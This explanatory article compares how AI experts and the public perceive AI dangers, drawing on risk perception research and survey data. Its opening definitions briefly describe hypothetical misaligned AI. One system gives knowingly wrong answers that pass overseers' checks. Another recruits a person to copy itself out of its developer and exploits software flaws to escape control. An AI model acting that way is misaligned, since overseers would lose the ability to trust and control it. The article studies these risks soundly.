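# Why AI experts and the public rank the dangers of AI differently

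## The three dangers, the people asked, and how perceived risk is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human thought, such as writing, programming or recognising images. For more than a decade, academics and polling firms have asked both the general public and people who build or study AI how dangerous it is. The two groups' answers sometimes match and sometimes differ widely. Psychologists met a similar puzzle in the 1970s over nuclear power, pesticides and other technologies. They founded the field of risk perception research, which examines what people mean when they call something risky, and why some hazards frighten them more than the death toll would suggest. Paul Slovic, one of the founders, argued in *Perception of risk* (1987), an article in *Science*, that those who regulate a technology need to understand how people think about its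 risks, or well-meant policies may fail.

### Misalignment, misuse and displacement

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. In the extreme case, humans lose control of it altogether. The DeepMind paper gives a less dramatic example, in which a system gives confident but wrong answers that pass its overseers' checks, even though it has learned enough to answer correctly. Shah and colleagues say that such a system "knowingly" causes harm, but they use the word very loosely, so it also covers a bias built in by training.

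Displacement means that AI replaces human labour and people lose jobs or income. For example, a publisher might stop hiring junior illustrators because an image generator does the work. Nobody in this example has bad intentions, and the software works as the buyer hoped.

Published classifications divide the risks differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to shape, sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability, and labour-market effects under systemic risks. A poll respondent asked about "malfunctions" may well think of a chatbot that gets a date wrong. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, separate mistakes from misalignment. If an AI agent running a power grid burns out a line because it has no information that the line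 needs maintenance, they count that as a mistake, though many people would call it AI out of control.

Some cases belong under two headings. A criminal can ask an AI system to find unknown flaws in software, which is misuse, or a misaligned system can exploit such flaws to escape its developer's control. A survey item about "AI cyberattacks" covers both. Shah and colleagues mention a mixed case in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help copy the system out of the company that built it. Displacement also overlaps with misalignment. A firm that hands its accounts department to AI agents puts people out of work and gives a misaligned system more means to do damage.

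Reducing one danger may increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an AI system that faithfully serves its user's goals will be a powerful tool for users with terrible goals, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A respondent could therefore rank misuse above misalignment because they are confident that engineers will solve alignment.

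### Who counts as an expert

Headlines about what "AI experts" fear can refer to at least four groups. AI researchers publish or work professionally on AI, whether or not they study its dangers. AI safety specialists work mainly on preventing serious harm from AI. Policy and security professionals work in government, think tanks, defence or cybersecurity, and may know a lot about terrorists or hackers but little about how developers train a model. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and they need no background in AI. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the criteria for this last label vary, and recent studies often use it to mean the pooled predictions of several expert forecasters.

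The mix of experts matters because people choose their specialities. Someone who already thinks misalignment could be catastrophic is more likely to make a career of preventing it, so a high estimate from safety specialists reflects both what they know and what they believed before they entered the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with framing effects and anchoring (when a number that respondents have just seen influences their answers).

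*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted in 2025) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Respondents were asked to suppose that machines could already do most human jobs as well as people can, and then to estimate the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within another 30 years. The median answer was 90% among people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 60% among a group from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 55% among a group from a Greek AI association, and 50% among the most-cited authors in AI. The question was about capability rather than danger, but the results show how much answers can differ among groups that a newspaper could all call "experts".

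Expertise in one danger also does not carry over to the next. The senior advisers to Bengio and colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Daron Acemoglu, an economist. Acemoglu's view probably deserves more weight on displacement, and Hinton's on misalignment.

### Four meanings of "most serious"

People asked to name the "most serious" danger must decide for themselves whether that means the most likely, most severe, most worrying or most urgent. Suppose a bookkeeper named Ruth answers all four versions of the question.

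| | Chance of serious harm within ten years | Harm if it happens (0–100) | Worry in an ordinary week (0–10) | Need for action this year (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 80% | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| Misuse | 50% | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| Misalignment | 5% | 100 | 2 | 9 |

Ruth ranks the three dangers in four different orders without contradicting herself, because each order answers a different question. She thinks displacement is the most likely, followed by misuse and then misalignment. Her order for severity is the reverse. She worries most about misuse, because a fraudster cloned her brother's voice last spring, then about displacement, and least about misalignment. But she ranks misalignment as the most urgent, then displacement, then misuse, because she thinks research on controlling AI needs a long start and retraining schemes take years, while banks are already working on fraud.

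Multiplying likelihood by severity can understate the dangers with the most extreme worst cases, because the severity scale stops at 100. The method gives displacement 16 points, misuse 20 and misalignment 5, so misuse ranks first. But if Ruth thinks that losing control of AI would be 25 times as bad as the worst misuse she has in mind, its severity should be 1,000, which would give misalignment 50 points and put it first.

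Real respondents also separate these meanings. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe a study of 21 women who rated ten imaginary accidents. Some killed many people in familiar ways, such as two jumbo jets colliding on a runway (600 dead). Others killed few but revealed a new problem, such as failing steering in a new model of car (three dead). Ratings of grief and suffering rose with the number of deaths, while ratings of worry, and of how much effort should go into preventing a repeat, rose with how much the accident revealed about a danger people had not understood. The sample was tiny, but the result fits the reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody at the time and transformed the industry.

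### The psychometric paradigm, step by step

Slovic and colleagues used an approach they called the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and the researcher looks for the qualities that correlate with perceived risk. Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two co-authors established the approach in a 1978 study of members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated that study online with 75 Americans in *What makes risk acceptable?*, keeping as close as they could to the original wording.

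The researcher first chooses the hazards. Fox-Glassman and Weber kept the 30 hazards used in 1978, which range from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power.

Participants then rate the overall risk of each hazard by putting the list in order, assigning 10 to the least risky item and scaling the rest against it. *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, explains that a 12 means 20% riskier than the bottom item and a 200 means 20 times as risky. In the replication, 33 people judged risk and the other 42 judged benefit. The instructions told the risk group to think about the risk of dying. That wording suits motorcycles better than job displacement, since losing a job seldom kills anyone directly. A study of AI that used the same wording would bias participants toward ranking displacement lower.

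Next come the qualities. Everybody rates all 30 hazards from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether harm comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- how far skill or care can avert the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread in the gut
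- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The researcher averages some 20,000 ratings across people to get a table of 30 rows and nine columns. Many of the columns rise and fall together, which makes them hard to interpret. For instance, people tend to say that the hazards they call voluntary are also controllable and well known.

Factor analysis deals with the overlap. It searches for a few underlying scores, the factors, from which one could nearly rebuild the whole table. With two factors, and with each column put on a common scale, the idea is

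rating ≈ *a* × (factor 1) + *b* × (factor 2)

where every hazard has its own two factor scores and every quality has its own *a* and *b*. These weights, called loadings, run from −1 to 1, and in this kind of analysis each equals the correlation between the quality and the factor. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data gut dread has a loading of −0.20 on factor 1 and 0.90 on factor 2. Squaring and adding the two gives 0.85, so the two factors account for about 85% of the variation in that column. Over all nine columns the figure is 84%. The computer supplies only the numbers; researchers look at which qualities load heavily on a factor and choose a name for it.

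Finally the researcher checks how well the factor scores predict the overall risk numbers from the start of the survey.

### Dread and unknown risk

The two factors are now usually called dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread risk if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, involuntary and likely to kill, if they feel visceral fear of it, and if those who bear the risk are not those who benefit. It scores high on unknown risk if it is new, if its harm is delayed or impossible to observe, and if neither scientists nor the people exposed to it understand it well.

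The make-up of the factors varies more than textbook diagrams suggest. Fox-Glassman and Weber report that in the 1978 data, involuntariness and lack of control grouped with unknown risk, while the ratings for dread and catastrophe loaded on both the dread and unknown-risk factors. By 2013, lack of control clearly grouped with dread, and involuntariness was split between the two factors. Other hazards can yield different factors. In *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*, Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005) had 125 lay people rate 83 ecological hazards on items from a list of 39 attributes and found six factors.

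In 2013, one step up on the dread factor raised perceived risk by 4.4 points, while one step up on the unknown factor lowered it by 4.5, on a scale where the average hazard scored about 35. People gave their highest risk ratings to things they dreaded and understood well, handguns above all. This result is a reason to test whether AI alarms people because it is new and obscure, rather than assume it.

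Another weakness is that rating scales may prompt concerns that respondents would not raise themselves. Slovic and colleagues note that respondents express concern for future generations when a questionnaire has a scale for it, but that nobody mentioned the subject in one survey with open-ended questions.

### Comparing hazards and comparing people

"Dreaded hazards seem riskier" can describe two patterns. A hazard-level correlation compares the average ratings of different hazards, while a person-level correlation compares different people's ratings of the same hazard. In this example, three invented people rate three hazards from 1 to 10, with dread before the slash and perceived risk after it.

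| | Bicycles | Surgery | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 / 1 | 4 / 4 | 7 / 7 |
| Ben | 2 / 4 | 5 / 7 | 8 / 10 |
| Carl | 3 / 1 | 6 / 4 | 9 / 7 |
| Average | 2 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 8 / 8 |

Across the hazards, average dread and average risk have a correlation of 1, so we can predict a hazard's risk rank from how much people dread it on average. Within any single hazard's column the correlation is 0, so how much a person dreads that hazard doesn't help us predict the risk score they give it. For example, Carl dreads nuclear power more than Ana does but gives it the same risk score.

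Actual data fall between these extremes. Slovic and colleagues calculated both figures from the ratings of 95 lay people. Across 30 hazards, dread correlated 0.68 with perceived risk, but among people rating the same hazard the average correlation was only 0.19. For the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, the figures were 0.71 and 0.26. Part of the drop is technical, because averaging cancels out careless answers, which remain when individuals are compared. Also, if everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread cannot explain why they disagree about its risk.

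Person-level figures can also be too high. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which groups American adults by their views of AI, cites an older finding that people who feel threatened by one technology tend to feel threatened by others. People who rate everything high make any two scales look related, so Slovic and colleagues adjusted for each person's rating habits before calculating their figures. The same care is necessary in studies of AI, one of which had people rate 71 scenarios.

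### Affect and availability

Psychologists often explain risk ratings by two mental shortcuts. The first is the affect heuristic, which is judging risk and benefit from one overall good or bad feeling. A person who likes chatbots then sees large benefits and small risks, and a person who dislikes them sees the opposite, even though useful things, such as surgery, are often dangerous. Slovic and colleagues mention a 1983 analysis that found this pattern in one group of respondents, while others readily called an activity both risky and beneficial. Fox-Glassman and Weber found practically no correlation between average risk and average benefit ratings across their 30 hazards. This is only weak evidence against the heuristic, because different people rated risk and benefit.

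The availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973, is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It works fairly well when the events people remember most easily are also the most common, but it misleads when journalists report mainly rare and dramatic ones. Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect it affected their own results. They ran their survey in August 2013, weeks after an airliner crashed in San Francisco and a gunman killed several people in Florida. Private flying and handguns each scored about two points higher on the seven-point catastrophe scale than in 1978, though they add that they cannot tell from their data what caused the change.

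## Experts and lay people on nuclear power, chemicals and other older hazards

### Thirty hazards in four orders

The belief that experts and the public judge risk differently rests surprisingly heavily on one study of 110 Americans, which Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein described in *Rating the Risks*. The three lay groups, all from Eugene, Oregon, were 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 college students, and 25 members of the Active Club, a service club for business and professional people. The experts were 15 people from around the United States who worked on risk assessment. They included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer, a biochemist and a government regulator of hazardous materials, so most of them probably had no special expertise in most of the 30 hazards in the study.

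The table gives the ranks of nine hazards, where 1 is the riskiest of the 30.

| | Experts | League | Students | Active Club |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Motor vehicles | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Handguns | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Police work | 17 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Pesticides | 8 | 9 | 4 | 15 |
| Surgery | 5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Mountain climbing | 29 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| Swimming | 10 | 19 | 30 | 17 |
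| X-rays | 7 | 22 | 17 | 24 |

Nuclear power is the best-known case of experts ranking a hazard as less risky than lay people did, but the experts ranked X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier than any lay group did. The lay groups also disagreed with one another. The League's ranking of pesticides was one place away from the experts' and six places away from the Active Club's.

The public's ranking has since proved stable. Fox-Glassman and Weber found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the risk ratings of 1978 and those they collected in 2013, and nuclear power still ranked second, behind handguns. They had no expert panel, so their study cannot show whether the experts' ranking was also stable.

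### Annual deaths and disastrous years

The researchers then found the best available figures on how many Americans died each year from 25 of the 30 hazards. The correlation between perceived risk and annual deaths was 0.92 for the experts, 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. Squaring these correlations shows that annual deaths account for about 85% of the variation in the experts' risk ratings and between 25% and 38% in the lay groups' ratings.

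The death figures for handguns and airlines came from counts of known victims, while those for nuclear power came from calculations about accidents that had not happened. For nuclear power, the study was therefore comparing some experts' opinions with other experts' models.

Part of the explanation for the gap is that lay people did not know the death tolls accurately. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe a study in which students and League members estimated the annual deaths from 41 causes. People generally knew which causes were the most and least common, but they overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They thought that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many, and that homicide killed about as many as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many.

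Newspaper coverage had a similar slant. Two newspapers on opposite coasts ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The correlation between people's estimates and the number of deaths the newspapers reported was about 0.70. Slovic and colleagues warn that editors may also print what readers already care about, so the correlation does not show that the newspapers caused the errors.

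But the League members and students who ranked nuclear power as the riskiest hazard also gave it the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year, so ignorance of the death toll cannot explain its rank. They were thinking about a bad year. The researchers asked how many times more people each hazard would kill in a "particularly disastrous" year, and multiplied the answer by the estimate for an average year. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. An official American study of reactor safety from 1975 had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and put the odds against it at about two million to one in any year with 100 reactors running. Prompt deaths exclude later cancers, so the two sets of numbers are not fully comparable, but the difference is still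 very large.

All four groups also rated the hazards on the nine qualities of the psychometric paradigm, and their average ratings were similar. The experts, like the other groups, rated nuclear power as catastrophic, involuntary and dreaded. Among the League members and students, dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years together accounted for about 90% of the variation in average risk ratings between hazards (multiple correlation 0.95). None of the nine qualities was related to the experts' risk ratings.

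Most textbooks conclude that experts use "risk" to mean expected deaths, while the public also counts dread and the potential for catastrophe. On this view, the disagreement over nuclear power is partly about what "risk" means, and telling the public the annual death tolls will not settle it.

The wording of the question may explain part of the result. The experts were asked to consider the risk of dying, and because they assessed risks for a living, they probably took the words literally and recalled the statistics. They might have answered quite differently if asked which hazard worried them most.

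The study also doesn't show that the experts were right about nuclear power. Slovic and colleagues say in *Facts vs. Fears* that their findings do not point unambiguously to either side as the more accurate. They quote the physicist John Holdren, who argued in 1976 that reactors are so complex that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis swamps the tiny accident probability that the analysis produces. Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose that an analysis puts the yearly chance of disaster at one in a million, but that there is a 1% chance that the analysts missed something and the true figure is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then

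0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 times the official figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Anyone who suspects that experts overlook things has a reason to rate a new and complex technology as riskier than its official estimate.

### How well the contrast survived

In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) found only nine empirical studies comparing experts with the public. They concluded that these studies offered little evidence that experts' judgements of risk differ from the public's or are more accurate.

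Critics have faulted the methods of the early research. The 30-hazard study used a mixed panel of only 15 experts, and its researchers recruited the lay groups by convenience in one town. In the later studies, the experts and lay people differed in more than expertise, a problem known as confounding. Panels of engineers and scientists have tended to be richer, better educated and more male than the public, and each of these traits is associated with lower ratings of many risks. If a panel of male physicists rates nuclear waste as safer than a cross-section of the public does, the difference may be unrelated to their knowledge of physics. A fairer test would compare the physicists with lay people of the same sex, age, income and education.

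The review found little evidence of a difference, which is a weaker claim than evidence of no difference, though people who cite it sometimes confuse the two. Flaws in the nine studies could have hidden a real gap as easily as created a false one. For radiation, the gap looks real. Slovic (2012) reports in *The perception gap* that surveys in the United States and elsewhere consistently find that the public sees high risk in nuclear power and nuclear waste and much lower risk in medical X-rays and natural radon gas. Most radiation experts rate the risks of nuclear power and waste lower than the public does, and the risks of X-rays and radon higher. A general tendency for experts to worry less could not produce differences in both directions. The experts' sex or income could not explain them either, unless these factors affected ratings of radon and reactors differently.

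There is less evidence on whether experts' judgments are more accurate. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, found only one earlier study that tested whether experts judge the size of a risk more accurately than lay people. In that study, a mixed panel of 15 experts did come closer to the real annual death rates. Wright and his co-authors compared insurance underwriters, who price risks to life for a living, with university students. Both groups had trouble estimating the scale of the numbers but ranked the lethal events quite well. Wright and his co-authors therefore questioned the common-sense assumption that professional risk assessors are better at judging the size of a risk. Since most surveys about AI ask for a ranking or a rating, the result is a reason not to assume that lay respondents' order must be worse.

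In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg says that experts' risk perception has the same structure as the public's and is usually at the same level. The exception he gives is risks that experts are themselves responsible for managing, which they judge to be drastically smaller than the public does.

CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts is merely* (2018) describes a Swedish study from 1994 in which specialists in nuclear waste and ionising radiation rated every hazard of the nuclear industry as low, but rated radon as high as the public did. Radon is also radioactive, so knowledge of radiation cannot by itself lead people to rate every radioactive hazard as low. One difference is that the industry controls its reactors and waste, while radon seeps from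 the ground into people's cellars.

This pattern has two possible explanations. People who manage a risk may play it down because their jobs and self-respect depend on its being under control, or they may rate it low because they know the safeguards, which nobody outside the industry has seen working. The Swedish specialists had no radon safeguards to know about, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

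Sjöberg's account also conflicts with the finding in *Rating the Risks* that experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. The most likely explanation is that those experts could recall death tolls, which were known for most of the 30 hazards, and so had little need to rely on impressions. Experts have no death toll to recall for a hazard that has not yet killed anyone.

### How much dread explains

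Sjöberg also criticizes the psychometric paradigm itself. The 90% figure for the League and the students describes averages. *A discussion of the limitations of the psychometric and cultural theory approaches* reports that the model explains only about 20% of the variance in perceived risk when individual answers are analyzed, and calls the model's apparent power "a statistical illusion" created by using mean values. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* also gives 20%, and says the model explains perhaps 15% of the variance in people's tolerance of a risk or their demand for its reduction.

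Explaining 20% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. That is respectable for a questionnaire, but it leaves 80% of the variance unexplained. Sjöberg thinks that novelty matters little, that dread is a weak predictor that researchers have measured badly, and that trust in science matters more than trust in the people who run a technology. *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* attributes most opposition to nuclear waste sites to a feeling that the hazard is "unnatural", which the nine original scales did not measure.

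The paradigm's defenders accept the low figures but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* separates two changes that critics tend to treat as one. The first is the move from average ratings to individual ratings. The second is the move from asking why people think nuclear power is riskier than bicycles to asking why Ana thinks nuclear power is riskier than Ben does. Each change lowers the explained variance by a similar amount. The qualities were meant to explain why people see some hazards as riskier than others, and they still do that well, even if they explain less of the difference between Ana and Ben.

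*Participant-focused analysis* (2008) goes further and finds that two factors, catastrophic potential and personal and social exposure, can also describe differences between individuals, and that the classic factors explain more about individuals than researchers had expected. In *Are Received Risk Perception Models Alive and Well?*, Sjöberg (2002) had already complained that two earlier papers of this kind used doubtful data, one with a very small convenience sample and the other with a very low response rate, and drew optimistic conclusions while reporting the usual low figures.

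Both sides have a point, but the defenders have the stronger argument about how dangers are ranked. A population's ranking of dangers reflects average ratings, so averages are the right thing to analyse. But the dread factor explains little about why half the voters fear a technology and the other half do not. These differences are harder to explain than average ratings, and an AI study that reports only a high correlation across averages does not explain them.

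People who think a hazard is very risky also do not always want that risk reduced. In 1978 people wanted larger reductions for the hazards they thought riskier, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of respondents. In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of only 0.19 and 0.25, neither of which was statistically significant. Their participants ranked handguns as the riskiest hazard but on average judged that level of risk to be about acceptable. They wanted motor vehicles, which they thought less risky, to become about five to eight times safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why the link disappeared.

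### Chemicals and nanotechnology

Toxicologists offer a cleaner comparison with lay people than a mixed panel of experts, because they all know the same subject. Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, surveyed 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology and 262 lay people. The questions covered general principles, such as how harm depends on dose, and particular chemicals.

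The groups differed most clearly on dose. Toxicologists think of a poison as harmful above a certain exposure. Many lay people treated chemicals as either safe or dangerous, and believed that even a small exposure to a dangerous one would almost certainly cause harm. Because the groups hold different beliefs about how chemicals cause harm, an expert who argues that the dose is tiny will not persuade a listener who doesn't think dose matters much.

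But the toxicologists disagreed sharply among themselves about whether animal tests can predict a chemical's effect on people, which is the foundation of much of their work. Those who worked in industry also saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. This looks like a milder version of Sjöberg's exception for risk managers, and it has the same ambiguity, since toxicologists who already think chemicals are mostly harmless may be more willing to work for a chemical company. Kraus and colleagues concluded that disputes over chemicals may stem as much from the limits of the science and disagreement among experts as from public misconceptions.

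Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, is more like AI because it reached the market before anyone had statistics on its harms. In *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007) gave 375 lay people and 46 experts short descriptions of 20 uses of nanotechnology and three other hazards, including asbestos. Both groups rated asbestos much riskier than the uses of nanotechnology. The experts gave lower risk ratings on average, as one would expect of people who work in the field.

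In both groups, however, applications that seemed more dreadful also seemed riskier, as did those for which people had less trust in the government agencies responsible. This contrasts with the 1979 finding that experts' risk ratings were unrelated to dread. It supports the suggestion that experts rely on death tolls when they are available and otherwise judge risk much as the public does, but give lower ratings overall. The support is modest because the study had only 46 experts, covered one technology and did not use random assignment.

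Siegrist and colleagues found that other factors mattered when they compared people rather than applications. Lay people saw less risk if they trusted the institutions involved, expected large benefits or liked technology in general. Among the experts, confidence in government agencies was an important predictor of how much risk they saw.

### Why useful things seem safe

It is odd that expected benefits affect how people judge risk, because a technology's usefulness is no evidence of its safety. Among technologies still in use, the more useful ones probably tend to be more dangerous, because people abandon things that are both dangerous and useless.

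*A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) used two different measures and found with both that people who saw high risk in a technology tended to see low benefit in it, and vice versa. The link depended on a person's overall evaluation of the technology. Someone who thought well of pesticides, for example, tended to see them as high in benefit and low in risk. The 2013 replication found no such link across its 30 hazards, but none of its participants rated both risk and benefit.

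A correlation could not show that feelings cause the pattern, so Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) ran two experiments, reported in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. In the first, some participants had to judge risks and benefits under time pressure. This should weaken the inverse relation between judged risk and benefit if people reach it by careful thought, but strengthen it if it comes from a quick good or bad feeling, since they have less time to consider anything else. The relation was stronger under time pressure. Carelessness would be a poor explanation for this result, because random answers weaken correlations.

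The second experiment tried to change the feeling directly. Participants read about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives, and the text described either the benefits or the risks as high or low. Texts about benefits gave no information about risks, and vice versa, but changing people's judgment of one still tended to shift their judgment of the other in the opposite direction. People who read that the benefits of nuclear power were high also came to think it less risky, and those who read that the risks were low came to think it more beneficial.

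Affect is the simplest explanation of these results. But readers who learned that a technology was very useful could also have inferred that governments and companies had put more effort into making it safe, and so lowered their risk estimates. The time-pressure result makes this less likely, because such inferences take time. Both experiments tested students rather than experts.

### Predictions for a new technology

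If people judge AI as they judged the older hazards, the public's average ranking of its dangers should closely follow dread and catastrophic potential. Loss of control or AI-assisted weapons should then rank above lost jobs on perceived risk, even among people who think lost jobs far more likely. Dread and catastrophic potential should be much worse at predicting which individuals are afraid, as dread was for the older hazards.

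Experts' risk ratings should differ most from the public's where harms can be counted. Banks keep records of fraud and governments keep records of unemployment, so experts' ratings of misuse and job displacement should track those numbers more closely than the public's do. Nobody has comparable records for catastrophic misalignment. Judging by the nanotechnology study, experts' ratings of that risk should rise and fall with dread, as the public's do, but at a somewhat lower level.

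Employment should matter as well. Sjöberg's exception implies that people who build AI systems will give low ratings to the failures they are paid to prevent, and ordinary ratings to dangers that others are responsible for, such as job displacement. The rule is harder to apply to AI safety specialists, who work on managing misalignment but in many cases entered the field because they feared it. If they rate misalignment higher than other AI researchers do, either the rule fails for them or their reasons for choosing the work outweigh its effect.

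If the results of the affect experiments hold for AI, people who find AI useful will see less danger in it, and an advertisement about AI's medical benefits will lower perceived risk even if it never mentions safety. This should apply to both misalignment and misuse, since a general liking for AI is not specific to either.

Researchers disagree about whether novelty makes people more afraid of a hazard. The classic account is that people fear what is new and poorly understood. Sjöberg says that newness hardly matters, and in the 2013 replication, hazards that scored high on the unknown factor seemed less risky than others. If newness does hardly matter, public fear of AI should not fade just because people get used to chatbots.

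## Studies that rate AI dangers on their perceived features

The most detailed ratings for checking these predictions come from *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI rated short statements about what AI might do within ten years. ("Misalignments" here means disagreements between the two groups, not AI systems with the wrong goals.) The study later appeared in the journal *AI & Society* as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

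### Seventy-one statements about AI

The 71 statements range from the mild ("promotes innovation") to the extreme ("destroys humanity"). Each participant rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales for how likely the development was, how risky it would be for the participant personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers call this last rating the development's value. They also asked about the risk to society, but left those answers out of the analysis because they were so close to the answers about personal risk.

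The preprint gives all scores on a scale from −100 to +100, so a likelihood score of 25 means that people leaned somewhat towards "will happen", not that they saw a 25% chance.

| Average over all statements | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts expected more of these developments to happen, and saw less risk and more benefit in them. All four differences are statistically significant, though Brauner and colleagues acknowledge the effects are small. The averages also depend on which statements the researchers chose. If they had added ten statements about medical diagnosis, both groups would probably have appeared more positive about AI.

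Half of each group finished within ten minutes. With 15 statements and five questions about each, a typical participant spent less than eight seconds per rating. The researchers describe the answers as affective evaluations. Such answers suit a study of risk perception, but the likelihood scores are not carefully considered forecasts. The answers also date from 2024 or earlier, when AI systems could do much less than they can now.

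Only 57 of the 119 academics called themselves experts or recognised authorities. The other 62 chose "well-informed" or "basic knowledge". The researchers had contacted about 450 people, drawn from their own networks and from lists of recent authors and conference speakers, and had asked them to pass the invitation on. This produced a convenience sample in which 77 academics lived in Germany and 10 in the Netherlands. Many were quite junior, and the median participant had five years' experience with AI. About 78% of the academics were men, compared with 48% of the public sample, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Some of the gap in risk ratings may therefore come from age and sex, a problem that also weakened older comparisons of experts and lay people.

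The two groups also answered in different languages, the experts in English and the public in German. If "high risk" sounds stronger in one language, one group's risk scores would all shift by a similar amount. That would distort the averages in the table but leave each group's ranking of the statements mostly intact, so the rankings are more reliable than the averages.

### Similar order, different levels

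Experts and the public ranked the statements in much the same order. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between their average likelihood scores was 0.73. For risk, the correlation is about 0.8, calculated from the averages that Brauner and colleagues list for each statement. Both groups gave their highest risk score to criminals misusing AI and their third-highest to AI determining warfare.

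The likelihood scores differed most on a few statements. Both groups leaned towards thinking that AI would not destroy humanity, but the experts did so much more strongly (−76 against −20 for the public). The public leaned towards thinking that AI would escape human control (18), while the experts leaned towards thinking it would not (−24). The public also thought it much more likely than the experts did that AI would make people lonely. The experts thought it much more likely that AI would improve people's health (69 against 20), favour certain groups of people (67 against 13) and be humorous (44 against −18).

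The gaps in perceived risk are on other, rather mundane topics. AI academics rated the risk of AI flying airliners by itself at −13, while the German public rated it at 37. For self-driving cars, the scores were −11 and 36. For AI destroying humanity, the gap was only 12 points.

The experts rated 17 of the 71 statements as riskier than the public did, including several about surveillance, manipulation and unfairness. They gave AI independently writing the news a risk score of 70, compared with 50 from the public, and AI favouring certain groups a score of 62, compared with 38. In older studies, experts also rated X-rays and radon as riskier than the public did.

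The experts' averages also spread much more widely than the public's, in both directions. Brauner and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experts have a more differentiated view of AI. That may be right, but careless answers could produce some of the same pattern, because they pull an average towards the middle. The public's value score was −66 for criminals misusing AI but only −43 for AI destroying humanity, which the experts scored at −81. Germans are unlikely to think extinction would be the lesser evil, so some respondents probably found the statement silly and ticked something moderate. The public's scores for the most extreme statements are therefore the least trustworthy in the study.

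The experts' average scores for individual statements are also imprecise. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 statements, so only about 25 experts rated any one statement. Given how much individual answers varied, each expert average has a margin of error of roughly 25 points either way. The margin for the public is around 7 points, with about 230 raters per statement.

### Misuse, lost control and lost jobs

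Six of the statements correspond fairly well to the dangers of misuse, misalignment and displacement.

| "In 10 years, AI…" | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| determines warfare | 40 | 24 | 72 | 66 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
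| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| threatens my professional future | −28 | −18 | −13 | 15 |

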